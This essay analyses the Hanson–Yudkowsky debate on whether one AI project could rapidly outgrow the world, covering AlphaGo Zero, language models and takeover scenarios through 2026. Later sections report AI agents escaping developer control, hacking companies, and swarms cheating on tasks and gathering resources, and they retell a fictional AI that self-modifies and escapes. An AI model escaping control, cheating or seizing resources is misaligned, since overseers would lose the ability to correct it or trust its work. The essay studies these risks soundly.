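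A reader of *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, raised a better objection, asking why a machine would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. The reader thought that developers would also have used any cheap hardware they could get by then. Companies later trained language models on large parts of the web well before the models approached human ability, much as the reader expected.

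In *AGI Foom* (2014), Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, looked at the history of data compression programs, because several researchers see compression as closely related to intelligence. Results on a standard collection of files had improved by 20% in the first seven years, but by less than 2% in the four years between the last two entries. McCluskey took this as evidence against increasing returns. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because no program can compress a file below the information it contains, so gains must shrink near that limit however good the programs become.

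*AGI Foom* also described Bostrom's two-part machine as unlikely, because general-purpose software seemed harder to speed up than specialised software. But McCluskey expected a one-time shift to faster growth when software reached human level. He told Hanson that even a collection of specialised modules might improve faster than Moore's Law in many fields, so Hanson's view of the mind does not by itself imply slow progress. McCluskey added that if an AI's abilities improved unevenly, people or simpler programs might exploit its remaining weaknesses.

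### Projects that start large

The review covers only projects that begin with a tiny share of the world's resources. That fits Yudkowsky's "brain in a box", which *Foom & Doom 1* describes as needing very little computing power. But Bostrom considered a wider range of projects, from hackers in a basement to secret military programmes, and he thought a government might take over a promising private project. A project that already had a tenth of the relevant capacity would need just over three doublings to match today's total, and Hanson's thousands of modules would be a smaller obstacle for it.

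The number of doublings needed also depends on which capacity is counted. Christiano pointed out that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90% if its kind of AI research became far more valuable than everything else, though he thought such an abrupt change was not very likely. The leading developers of 2026 would need fewer doublings if measured by their share of AI research than by their share of the world economy.

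Fox suggested that the United States might have dominated the world in 1945 by using its first atomic bombs without restraint. Grace found this plausible but replied that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group within it would have struggled to take control. The example supports Hanson's doubts about small projects but also shows why they may not apply to a government.

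### Did Bostrom argue for a foom?

In a note added to his review in November 2014, Hanson praised Bostrom's analysis of the consequences of a foom and of possible policies. But he wrote that Bostrom had only mentioned some factors that could make a foom more or less likely, and had given no argument for expecting one.

This is unfair if taken literally. Bostrom devoted a chapter to takeoff speed and concluded that a takeoff "will likely be explosive". Grace, who did not think his argument worked, reconstructed it in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*. In her reconstruction, once a machine reaches human level, the effort put into improving it increases while recalcitrance falls or stays the same, so it reaches the crossover within minutes to years. Its own growing ability then takes it to superintelligence, again within minutes to years.

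She found the step leading to the crossover the most controversial, and used Google to show how far away a crossover can be. Suppose Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, and Google makes its search engine 10% faster. This saves them 0.05% of their time, so they make the next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. For the feedback to matter much, Google's products would have to help with nearly everything its employees do.

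Grace also modelled a project that begins a tenth as large as the world and gets most of its improvements from outside. It reaches the crossover only when it is as large as the world. In such a case, recursive self-improvement cannot explain how the project caught up, because its own work was not the main source of its growth until then. She added in the later discussion that if most improvements come from outside before the crossover, the outside world is probably improving about as fast as the project.

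Hanson was right that Bostrom's argument was missing something. Bostrom argued that a machine might improve quickly and that a quick takeoff would favour the leader, but he explained much less well why one project would improve so much faster than everyone else. A member of the reading group complained that Bostrom gave no sense of how much effort would increase or where the crossover would be.

Hanson overstated how extreme the book's claim was. He described its premise as a takeover "within a few weeks", but Bostrom's moderate takeoff could last years. A year-long takeoff requires much less extraordinary growth, as the table shows, but it also gives rivals more time to catch up. Bostrom's case for a single winner is therefore strongest for the fastest takeoffs, which are also the least plausible. Christiano and McCluskey both thought that the outcome depended mainly on speed. Christiano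 agreed that very fast progress could give one project a decisive advantage, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if progress was slower.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the academic journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) wrote that Bostrom "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid takeoff and quoted Hanson's argument about modules. Brundage still thought the book made a persuasive case for studying the risks.

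He also cited Grace as having found little evidence that more funding speeds up a technology. This made her finding sound broader than it was, because she had looked only at renewable energy. Governments greatly increased funding for it around 1980, yet several measures of progress stayed on surprisingly straight lines. She noted that she had not investigated further.

Brundage's other sceptic was the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that exponentially growing complexity might one day stop AI research from making much progress. Bengio noted that whales and elephants have larger brains than people but are not superintelligent. If he is right, there may be no intelligence explosion anywhere, which is a stronger conclusion than Hanson's.

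### The exception for ems

As in the Jane Street debate, Hanson made an exception for ems, which he accepted could plausibly bring a sudden gain. This is consistent with his modules argument, because a project that completes an em moves a great deal of existing intelligence into a machine at once instead of creating the modules one by one.

Bostrom explained why progress might be easy after the first em. Making the first em requires a huge effort to scan a brain and interpret the images, but improving it is mostly a software problem. Programmers could increase the number of neurons in one area and test the result, or scan people with other talents. If computers were already cheap when the first em worked, there might also be many easy ways to save computing power that programmers had not yet tried. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to rise again once they had found these.

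Hanson set ems aside in the review because Bostrom thought it fairly likely that ordinary software would reach human level first. But the exception is hard to limit to ems. A machine that learns from a library also acquires abilities that people have already developed, though less completely than a copied brain does. If it can acquire them suddenly, a project may not need to invent thousands of modules itself.

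### A dispute about values

In another follow-up, *Regulating Infinity*, Hanson asked why people feared a foom. He saw the fear as an extreme form of conflict between generations. He argued that if people live longer and society changes faster, the old will share the world with descendants whose values they dislike more. He said some futurists assume the worst case and want a single superintelligent computer to take over the world and stop values from changing. He compared this with the totalitarian projects of the twentieth century. He doubted that people could coordinate well enough to control such changes, or that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

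Some readers thought it unfair to describe AIs as descendants. Hanson answered that people could not be worried merely because AIs are made of metal. He thought the real causes of their worry must be fast growth and values that change easily. This leaves out the possibility that designers mistakenly give an AI the wrong goals from the beginning. The post adds no new reason to doubt a foom, but it shows why the question matters, since no single computer could fix everyone's values if no project can outgrow the rest.

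### What was new since 2011

Much of the review repeats what Hanson had argued at Jane Street. He again argued that detail matters more than architecture, attributed most software progress to cheaper hardware, and credited culture for humans' success over other primates. He added an explanation of IQ based on shared modules and the point that a secretive project loses income. He also asked more directly how one project could out-innovate everyone else.

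Hanson was less cautious about his exception for ems than he had been in 2011, when he thought a sudden gain from them unlikely. In the review he simply called it plausible. He also left out Douglas Lenat, his main authority in 2011, and relied on his own years in AI research.

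## AlphaGo Zero and later systems as evidence

In his 2014 review, Hanson wrote that he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference in AI. In 2017, Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was an example. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, published the program that October. It had learned the board game Go without studying any human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

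### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. The search uses these to explore 1,600 lines of play, and usually arrives at better move probabilities, π, than the network's own. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had the program play itself and then adjusted the network to reduce

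(z − v)² − π · log p,

where z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (They also added a small penalty for large parameters.) The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the second as its moves come to resemble those the search preferred. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. This is a feedback loop, but not recursive self-improvement, because the program never changed its own learning method or search procedure.

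The three days of training took a great deal of computing. The program played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about 12 years of continuous play, so some 1,500 games must have been running at once. Adjusting the network took another 64 graphics processors. Yudkowsky's post mentions four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, but the finished program needed those only to play a match.

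DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days and compared it with its predecessors. A lead of 200 rating points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Best-known result | Learned from human games | Chips used in play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
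| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-made features. It was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero was rated only 327 points above Master, and its long final training run may explain some of that gain. Most of the improvement since the Lee Sedol match therefore came from a better design, not from discarding human knowledge.

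Silver and colleagues also tested parts of the design separately. Switching to a residual network, a type that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging two networks into one added about 600 more. These are large gains from architecture, which Hanson said he had never seen.

### What Yudkowsky concluded

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that, on Hanson's view, accumulated human knowledge should have been a barrier to rapid gains. People had built up Go openings and tactics over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero did better without being taught them. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later played new ones more often. It was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners pick up early.

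Yudkowsky also thought that one laboratory could not have got so far ahead if Hanson's theory were right. The theory implied that adapting AI to any field should require many components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler, and Yudkowsky supposed that others could not build it because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's skill at using existing ideas, or both. This is his weakest point, because DeepMind was relying on shared innovations, as Hanson expected projects to do. Researchers elsewhere had published both the residual network and the search method. DeepMind's lead also did not last. In May 2018 Facebook released its own version of the program, which also beat professionals, and let anyone download it.

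His third argument was about speed. Go programs had never come close to beating a professional, yet within two years they were far better than any human, and no program had improved itself. He concluded that something resembling a foom could happen even without the feedback loop he had emphasised in 2008.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. He replied that people had needed centuries to learn the game under the same conditions. He added that if Hanson now wanted to claim that even a very fast learner cannot pick up some facts about the real world quickly, Hanson should write that assumption down so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

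### What Hanson replied

Hanson answered the next day that the question was still whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. He thought progress averaged over all those tasks had been slow, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates, an estimate that now looks much too long.

Hanson put AlphaGo Zero in a family of simple general tools that do certain jobs better than any person, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He said computer scientists had found many of these tools and would find more. But he had argued in 2014 that most problems need complicated combinations of tools, so he did not consider one more tool much evidence either way. He added that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

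In 2016, after the first AlphaGo results, Hanson had made a similar point by comparing firms with nations. One invention can transform a firm's product, but a nation does so many things that no single invention changes its total output much. He thought a machine able to do most human jobs would be more like a nation, and a Go program more like a product.

A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was not just one more tool, because it had replaced a complicated combination of tools. Earlier Go programs had needed hand-made features and rules of thumb, and removing them made the program better. This is a good objection to Hanson's general claim about software, but it does not show that the same simplification would work for a task without exact rules. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator of Go, which could compute the position after any move and determine who had won at the end.

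*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) showed that the method could also reach a superhuman level in chess and shogi within 24 hours, starting from the rules alone. Like Go, chess and shogi are board games in which both players see everything, so this did not answer Hanson's main objection.

Results outside board games were mixed. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II began by imitating human players. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* makes the same claim about OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but that program learned without human games, using rewards that people designed. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding. DeepMind later predicted most protein structures accurately, but its program learned from structures that laboratories had worked out over decades.

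### What each would have had to predict

A result favours one theory over another only if it was more likely under the first. Suppose a program like AlphaGo Zero had a 20% chance of appearing by 2017 if Yudkowsky was right, and a 10% chance if Hanson was. Its appearance would then double the odds that Yudkowsky was right. Someone who began at 1%, which in 2008 was the most Hanson allowed for a foom, would move to about 2%. Moving from 1% to 50% would take a result 99 times as likely under Yudkowsky's view as under Hanson's.

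AlphaGo Zero does not count heavily against Hanson, because he had not said that no program could master even a closed game without human knowledge, and Yudkowsky had not expected such a program at about that time. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this to mean that reality was more extreme than his own position, but it also means that his theory had not predicted how AI would progress at Go.

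In 2017, one of Hanson's readers, who found his view more convincing than Yudkowsky's, proposed a better test. The reader would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

### Measuring lumpiness with citations

On a podcast, Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson replied in March 2018 that one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur, and that one large advance in AI should not change expectations about AI progress much either. He added that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

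He also proposed using citations to test whether AI progress is unusually *lumpy*, meaning that it comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. He thought one team could jump far ahead only if progress were this lumpy. Large advances attract more citations than small ones, so a lumpier field should have more unequal citations. He cited a review in the journal *Science* that divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. After this adjustment, most disciplines followed nearly the same roughly lognormal curve. He expected recent machine learning to follow it too. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that even mathematics, which people imagine as a few powerful results, has the same distribution as other fields.

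Hanson did not plot the curve for recent machine learning, which was the comparison that mattered. He had evidence that most disciplines are alike and expected machine learning to be no exception. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation research, reports that citation distributions vary by field, year, journal and institution. Hanson's adjustment removes some of that variation, but a new, fast-growing field may still not follow the same curve as the others.

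The shared curve is also very uneven. If the logarithms of the citation counts have a standard deviation of 1.1, for example, the top 1% of papers receive about 11% of all citations and the top 10% receive about 43%. Hanson told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers account for a relatively small part of the total, which is true of the top 1% in this example but hardly of the top 10%. *Lumpiness*, a page on a personal wiki, asks how uneven a distribution must be before it counts as lumpy, and whether ordinary unevenness might be enough for a foom.

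Hanson himself noticed another weakness, which is that researchers may cite a paper according to its rank within its field, regardless of the size of the advance. Every field has a best paper, a second-best and so on, so citation patterns would then look the same whether a field made large or small advances. He thought researchers were unlikely to cite papers this way, and suggested checking the value of patents as well.

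Some readers objected that companies keep their most important work secret. Hanson replied that people who called recent progress lumpy were pointing to published results, so his test could use them too. His reply is fair for AlphaGo Zero, but less so for later models whose developers publish little.

The most serious objection is that many small advances can produce one large jump. A commenter gave the example of the atomic bomb, whose explosive yield stayed at zero through each design improvement until together they raised it to 22 kilotons. Citations measure the size of each contribution, but a foom depends on the effect of combining them. AI Impacts measured jumps more directly in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the number of years of earlier progress each one equals. It found no convincing argument for expecting a large jump in AI, but called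 the question open.

By 2019 Hanson was "happy to admit" that AlphaGo looked like a lump. He thought it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing, though he gave no figures. He also said that examples of a single innovation greatly improving a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. DeepMind's tests of its network design come close to being such examples, but only within one game.

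### Language models: a short program and a mass of text

Large language models test the 2011 question of architecture versus content better than AlphaGo Zero does, because they do many kinds of tasks. A model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. The transformer learns translation, law and computer code in the same way, without programmers writing a separate part for each.

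A large language model's design is much smaller than what the model learns. A programmer can write the basic architecture of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, in a few hundred lines of code. The trained model has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than 4,000 times the 75 megabytes that Yudkowsky allowed in the Jane Street debate for the inherited design of a human body.

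In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky treated how much detail a capable mind contains and who has to put it there as a single question. Hanson was right that it contains a vast amount, but he expected people to accumulate that detail slowly, part by part. Instead, a general learning method absorbed most of it within months. It could do so only because people had already written so much down. GPT-3 is therefore built largely from human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

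*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives several signs of how much content matters. Developers have to decide how much of the training text should be code and how much should be in other languages. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model credits more people with work on data (18) than on architecture. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through a hundred small things. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the main change in GPT-4 was more computing power and that the first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy fixes that later ones drop. Meta's experience with Llama 3 in 2024 fits part of each account. The model's design hardly differed from Llama 2's, and Meta attributed most of the improvement to better data and a larger training run.

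The test that Hanson's reader proposed in 2017 therefore came out largely in Yudkowsky's favour. Models became far more capable while their basic design stayed about as simple. However, the work around the design grew more complex, including selecting data, running the later stages of training and managing thousands of chips.

Computing power is harder to assign to either side. One commenter compared algorithmic progress with the growth in computing power between 2012 and 2020. Better algorithms had made image recognition 44 times as efficient, by an OpenAI estimate, while the computing power used in a large training run had grown more than 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 70% of the combined growth. Other readers thought the 44-fold figure unreliable, and estimates of algorithmic progress in vision vary widely. By contrast, Kaplan said in 2026 that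 algorithms have dominated the gains in more recent years.

Algorithms and computing power are also hard to separate as sources of progress. Since some algorithms help mainly on large computers, a good design may help a developer with many chips much more than one with few. That makes architecture important, as Yudkowsky said, but not in a way that would help a small team in a basement.

A more recent method trains language models more like AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, described alongside R1, learned to reason by attempting math and programming problems and being rewarded for correct answers, without human examples of step-by-step reasoning. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a machine can go beyond imitation. But R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a huge body of human text, the kind of content Hanson emphasized, and the method works best where a computer can check the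 answer.

### What the two men said about these models

In 2021 Yudkowsky called it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise. He thought Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist, because on Hanson's view each field should need its own training. He also recalled arguing that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", a part of the brain just for that job. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the 2013 book did not find this argument. The book does contain a related claim, that a machine with human-like ability in one difficult job would be able to learn many others, but it says much less about whether the design would be simple.

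Yudkowsky was also surprised by how quickly the models improved with more computing power. On this point the evidence favors Hanson, who had written after the Jane Street debate that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources".

Hanson made his most testable statement about architecture just before these models became famous. His post *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) discussed a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to build powerful AI from many separate services. One critic, Rohin Shah, answered that in vision and language a single system trained as a whole had worked better than one assembled from parts. Hanson called it "a vast exaggeration" to conclude that much broader systems would have little internal structure, and he expected them to need a lot more than the systems of 2019 had. So far his prediction has been mostly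 wrong about the design of the network itself, although companies now surround their models with search tools, memory and other software.

Hanson (2023) wrote in *AI risk, again* that ChatGPT and similar models had "spooked a great many". In another essay that year, he argued that a foom would require three things that are each quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. Language models look like a clear case of a technology that improves abilities broadly, but they are weaker evidence of the other two because rivals have usually matched each new model within months.

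### Which of the older claims look wrong

Hanson's 2014 claim that a project would need to build thousands of good modules has held up worst. A trained network may well contain thousands of specialised parts, but training creates them. This removes one of his main reasons for thinking a single project could not improve quickly at everything. But it does not give that project a lead, because rivals can train the same kind of network on much the same text.

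Hanson's reliance on Lenat in 2011 also looks weaker now, since language models learned to read without a hand-built store of common sense. His remark that new architectures mostly rearrange old ones is more defensible. Researchers had used attention, the transformer's central mechanism, in translation programs for about three years before the transformer appeared. He was also largely right that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. The neural network that began the current boom in 2012 used known techniques on graphics processors.

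Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were missing, each the size of Pearl's work on causality. He seems to have been wrong about the kind of insight needed, since language models owe little to any theory of causal reasoning. The number is almost impossible to check, because the transformer could count as one insight, or as four or five if attention and its later refinements count separately.

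Yudkowsky's 2013 expectation that AI would be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware" poorly predicted the next decade. In 2021 he attributed the heavy use of computing power to researchers' limitations rather than to a basic fact about computer science. Better researchers might have managed with less, but no one can test this by looking at the AI that researchers actually built. Hanson had defended Cyc in a similar way despite its failures.

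## What each man changed and what he kept

Both men could explain the results that went against them, so their arguments about AlphaGo Zero and language models do not show whether either changed his mind. Four kinds of change would show up in their writing: a different probability for foom, a wider or narrower claim under the same word, a new reason for the same claim, or different advice about what people should do. These changes can happen independently. For example, someone can become surer of disaster while no longer believing in the mechanism that first made him expect it.

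| Date | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Foom has a chance below 1%; machine intelligence is likely within a century | Foom has a chance above 10%, by Hanson's reading; it might take two years |
| 2011 | Somebody should work on foom, but it is not the likeliest scenario | A small team with a few deep insights could start one |
| 2013 | Past growth is weak but useful evidence | A takeoff spread over many AIs is "not completely unthinkable" |
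| 2014 | Software may rival people "in centuries" | – |
| 2017 | Foom is still much less likely than Yudkowsky thinks | Something like a foom can happen without self-improvement |
| 2021 | – | Simple designs generalise sooner than he expected |
| 2022 | Architecture matters substantially, but foom still looks unlikely | Humanity will probably fail and should "die with dignity" |
| 2023 | Foom is logically possible; slowing AI is a mistake | – |
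| 2025 | – | Nobody should build superintelligence; the case does not depend on a fast takeoff |
| 2026 | – | AI agents have already escaped their developers' control |

The only probabilities of foom in the table date from 2008, and Hanson supplied both.

### Hanson's objection and its supports

In August 2017, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson recalled giving foom a "much lower probability" than Yudkowsky did. He returned to the question in May 2022 in "Foom Update", a post reprinted in *Our Future*, an online collection of his essays. The new AI models impressed him because they did so many tasks with such simple designs. But he thought they offered little support for foom, because they did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and the best was not much better than the second or third best.

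If he counts the absence of self-improvement as weak evidence against foom, he must count its appearance as at least weak evidence for it. The second of his two observations still holds, but the first no longer holds in the same form, because by August 2026 AI was doing part of Anthropic's research largely on its own.

Hanson's forecasts of when AI will arrive have also shifted. In 2008 he thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century. In "An Outside View of AI Control", also in *Our Future*, he put advanced AI several centuries away unless ems came first. In March 2023, in "AI Risk, Again", he expected the economy's next great transition within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, perhaps in the form of ems. These statements are compatible, since an event can be more likely than not within one century and almost certain within three. Still, his emphasis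 moved to later dates while AI was advancing quickly.

Hanson also came to expect slower growth after the transition. In 2008 he estimated that the economy would double every week to month, and in 2023 he wrote "every few months or faster". Doubling every three months would be 60 times as fast as today's fifteen years, which is close to the speedup that industry brought. Doubling every week would be about 780 times as fast, a bigger speedup than any in his historical series. Part of his reason for the change was that a fully automated factory already takes a few months to double.

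Hanson's definition of foom has also varied. It took a few weeks in his 2014 review, "hours to months" in 2017, and days to weeks in 2022. The 2017 definition also allows for two causes. A project could start a foom by finding a better architecture or by reaching a size at which a larger system becomes disproportionately more capable. He defined an architectural change as "just a discrete change with big consequences", which could cover a jump from more data or more chips. His earlier argument that a project would have to build thousands of modules does not address a size threshold of this kind.

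By 2023 Hanson had added conditions to the scenario. The AI must keep others from using its key innovation, manage its own huge coordination problems and act as a full agent with its own goals. For the feared disaster to happen, its goals must also end up almost unrelated to its owners', and the usual tests must fail to reveal this. Each added condition can only make the scenario less likely. If the five conditions were independent and each had a 60% chance, all five would hold only 8% of the time. They are not independent, though, since an AI that could not coordinate its own parts would be unlikely to outgrow the world. Some of them also have nothing to do with the 2008 question, because a perfectly obedient AI could outgrow the world too. Hanson could therefore consistently give the 2023 scenario a low probability and a local explosion a higher one.

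Hanson's main objection has hardly changed. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he wrote that progress is often lumpy in a narrow field, but that the lumps average out over a wide one. If there are 100 equally important fields, each with a 10% chance of doubling its productivity in a given year, any one field stands still in most years, but the average grows by about 10% a year, and by between 7% and 13% in most years. This works only if the jumps are independent. If one method improves every field at once, the average jumps as sharply as any single field does. Hanson found it implausible that being better at mental tasks has a common essence that would allow this. Language models improved at many tasks together, which is evidence that skills at different mental tasks have more in common than he supposed.

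Hanson made some concessions on his supporting reasons. In 2022 he accepted that architecture had a "substantial influence" on how well the new systems performed, though perhaps no more than it had in earlier AI. He had granted less in 2014. In 2023 he granted that the human, farming and industrial revolutions were each, in a sense, probably the result of a single innovation. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to an industry that needed thousands of inventions. He added that large parts of the world had grown together in those cases. That is true of farming and industry, but it fits early humans poorly, since by his 2008 account the other apes could not copy them.

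Hanson's advice became firmer. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later. In his 2022 essay he did not object to small groups working on unlikely scenarios, but he recommended that everyone else invest their money and spend the proceeds once there were real systems to study. By 2023 he was also arguing against slowing AI down. He feared that regulation would stop progress altogether, as he thought it had largely done with nuclear power.

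The advice to wait is sound only if foom is unlikely and AI is far off. At 5% interest, $1 million grows to about $130 million in a century but only $1.3 million in five years. Someone who agrees with Hanson about foom but expects very capable AI within five years therefore gains little by waiting.

### Yudkowsky's changing route to the same danger

Yudkowsky changed his reasons more than Hanson did. In 2008 his argument centred on an AI that rewrites itself. After AlphaGo Zero, he thought a very rapid gain in ability could happen without self-rewriting. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's views that Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts that AI with human-level generality will quickly lead to superintelligence. One of its examples is Go, where programs spent little time at the level of top professionals. This is good evidence that human ability is not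 a natural stopping point, but it does little to support the idea of a local explosion, since DeepMind's lead did not last.

The Go example also fits awkwardly with the outcomes that Yudkowsky said in 2008 would count against him. One was a smooth rise to average human ability with hardly any self-modification, and language models came close to that. Yet in 2017 he counted fast progress without self-improvement in his favour. Both judgements can be right only if progress has to be abrupt to support him, in which case Go does and language models mostly don't.

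In 2021 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Paul Christiano, who expected weaker AIs to transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived. Christiano described the opposing view as one in which economic growth rises from 3% a year to 3,000% without spending any time near 30%. Yudkowsky complained that this failed to engage with what people on his side believed. Christiano was asking how much the world would change before the strongest AIs arrived, whereas Hanson had asked whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because a gradual takeoff could still end with one project far ahead, and a sudden one could happen in many places at once.

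Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the idea of a fast takeoff gets only two sentences in the introduction. It plays a larger part in the book's story of a takeover. In the story, an AI company's engineers give a new model called Sable several technical advances, and the company then leaves it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to change its own parameters and gain new skills, and it later escapes. Yudkowsky kept the idea of self-improvement, but in this story it starts from a system that a company's engineers have already made very capable, instead of one built in a basement.

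The book's main proposal combines a newer belief of Yudkowsky's with an old one. He and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier notes that the largest training runs use tens of thousands. Controlling chips makes sense only if chips matter, and Yudkowsky had played down their importance in 2013. But a limit as low as eight makes sense mainly if better algorithms could one day make a handful of chips dangerous, which is close to what he had always thought.

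Yudkowsky's advice changed the most. When he cofounded his institute in 2000, he wanted to build superintelligence himself. In 2013 he still saw some hope in a well-intentioned singleton. By the time of Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he was telling people that almost nothing would help and that they should die with dignity. The 2025 book is less resigned, since it proposes a ban, but it rules out the well-intentioned singleton he had once hoped for.

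A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares (as So8res) and Sabien (2026) reviewed events since its publication in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They described agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and later hacked other companies. Swarms of these agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents are strong evidence that developers can lose control of AI without a foom, because nothing in them outgrew the rest of the world. They are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's original scenario, in which a single project's AI outgrows everyone else.

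### Whether the danger still needs a local explosion

Hanson has argued since 2017 that without foom there is little reason for society as a whole to worry about AI now. The only other reason he could see was a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one. He wrote in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that firms and nations are already far more powerful than any individual, and that law, competition, social norms and politics keep them mostly under control. He expected the same methods to work on AIs as long as no single AI became stronger than everyone else.

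In the 2022 essay Hanson gave the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran an army could do serious damage before its government cut off its supplies, but he compared this to a coup, a familiar danger. In 2023 he estimated how much AIs might take for themselves by looking at what leaders now take from their organisations. Even if AIs took two or four times as much, he thought people would still have a rich and growing future.

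Several readers denied that foom was the only serious worry. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, drafted in 2017 and posted after Hanson's 2019 essay on lumpiness, began from his claim about foom. A commenter on that post cited Christiano as someone who did not think foom highly likely but still considered the work urgent. A reader of Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) made the same point about people who expect a slow takeoff. A commenter on a LessWrong *Linkpost* to the 2022 essay complained that Hanson gave his own argument for safety without answering the arguments for risk.

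That complaint is partly fair, because Hanson's comparison with coups assumes that failures are independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each rely on an AI that has a 1% chance of turning against its owner in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms lose control each year, and the other 990 can help contain the damage. If all the firms use copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, there may instead be a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case nobody is left to help. This can happen without any project outgrowing the world, if people give similar AIs control of many things before they discover the flaw.

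Collier reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, denied that his arguments depended on a fast takeoff. This would be a concession to Hanson if Yudkowsky had also lowered his estimate of how likely a local explosion is, but he has not said that he did. He can believe that a local explosion is likely and also that AI would be deadly without one, and he had already argued a version of the second point at Jane Street.

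If AI remains dangerous without a local explosion, Hanson can no longer show that AI is safe by showing that such an explosion is unlikely. But Yudkowsky now has to defend claims he could avoid when his scenario was one AI overwhelming everyone within days. In a takeoff that lasts years and involves many AIs, it matters a great deal whether the AIs cooperate with each other and whether people learn from early failures. In a 2022 essay, Hanson attributes to Yudkowsky the view that advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system, and calls that view quite implausible.

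Collier objected on the second of these points. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Collier thought this required a sharp break between that system and earlier ones, because if progress is continuous, people can study systems that are nearly as capable and correct their mistakes. The reply is that an AI too weak to take over gives limited practice in handling one that could. But how capable an AI must be to take over depends on how well the rest of the world defends itself, partly with other AIs. If progress is gradual, the argument therefore gives much better support to the claim that AI might kill everyone than to the certainty in the book's title.

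Christiano's position had become much more alarming by late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano expected very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that he called for a pause. This supports Yudkowsky on how urgent the danger is, but it does not show that a single small project will outgrow the world.

### Two readings of the record

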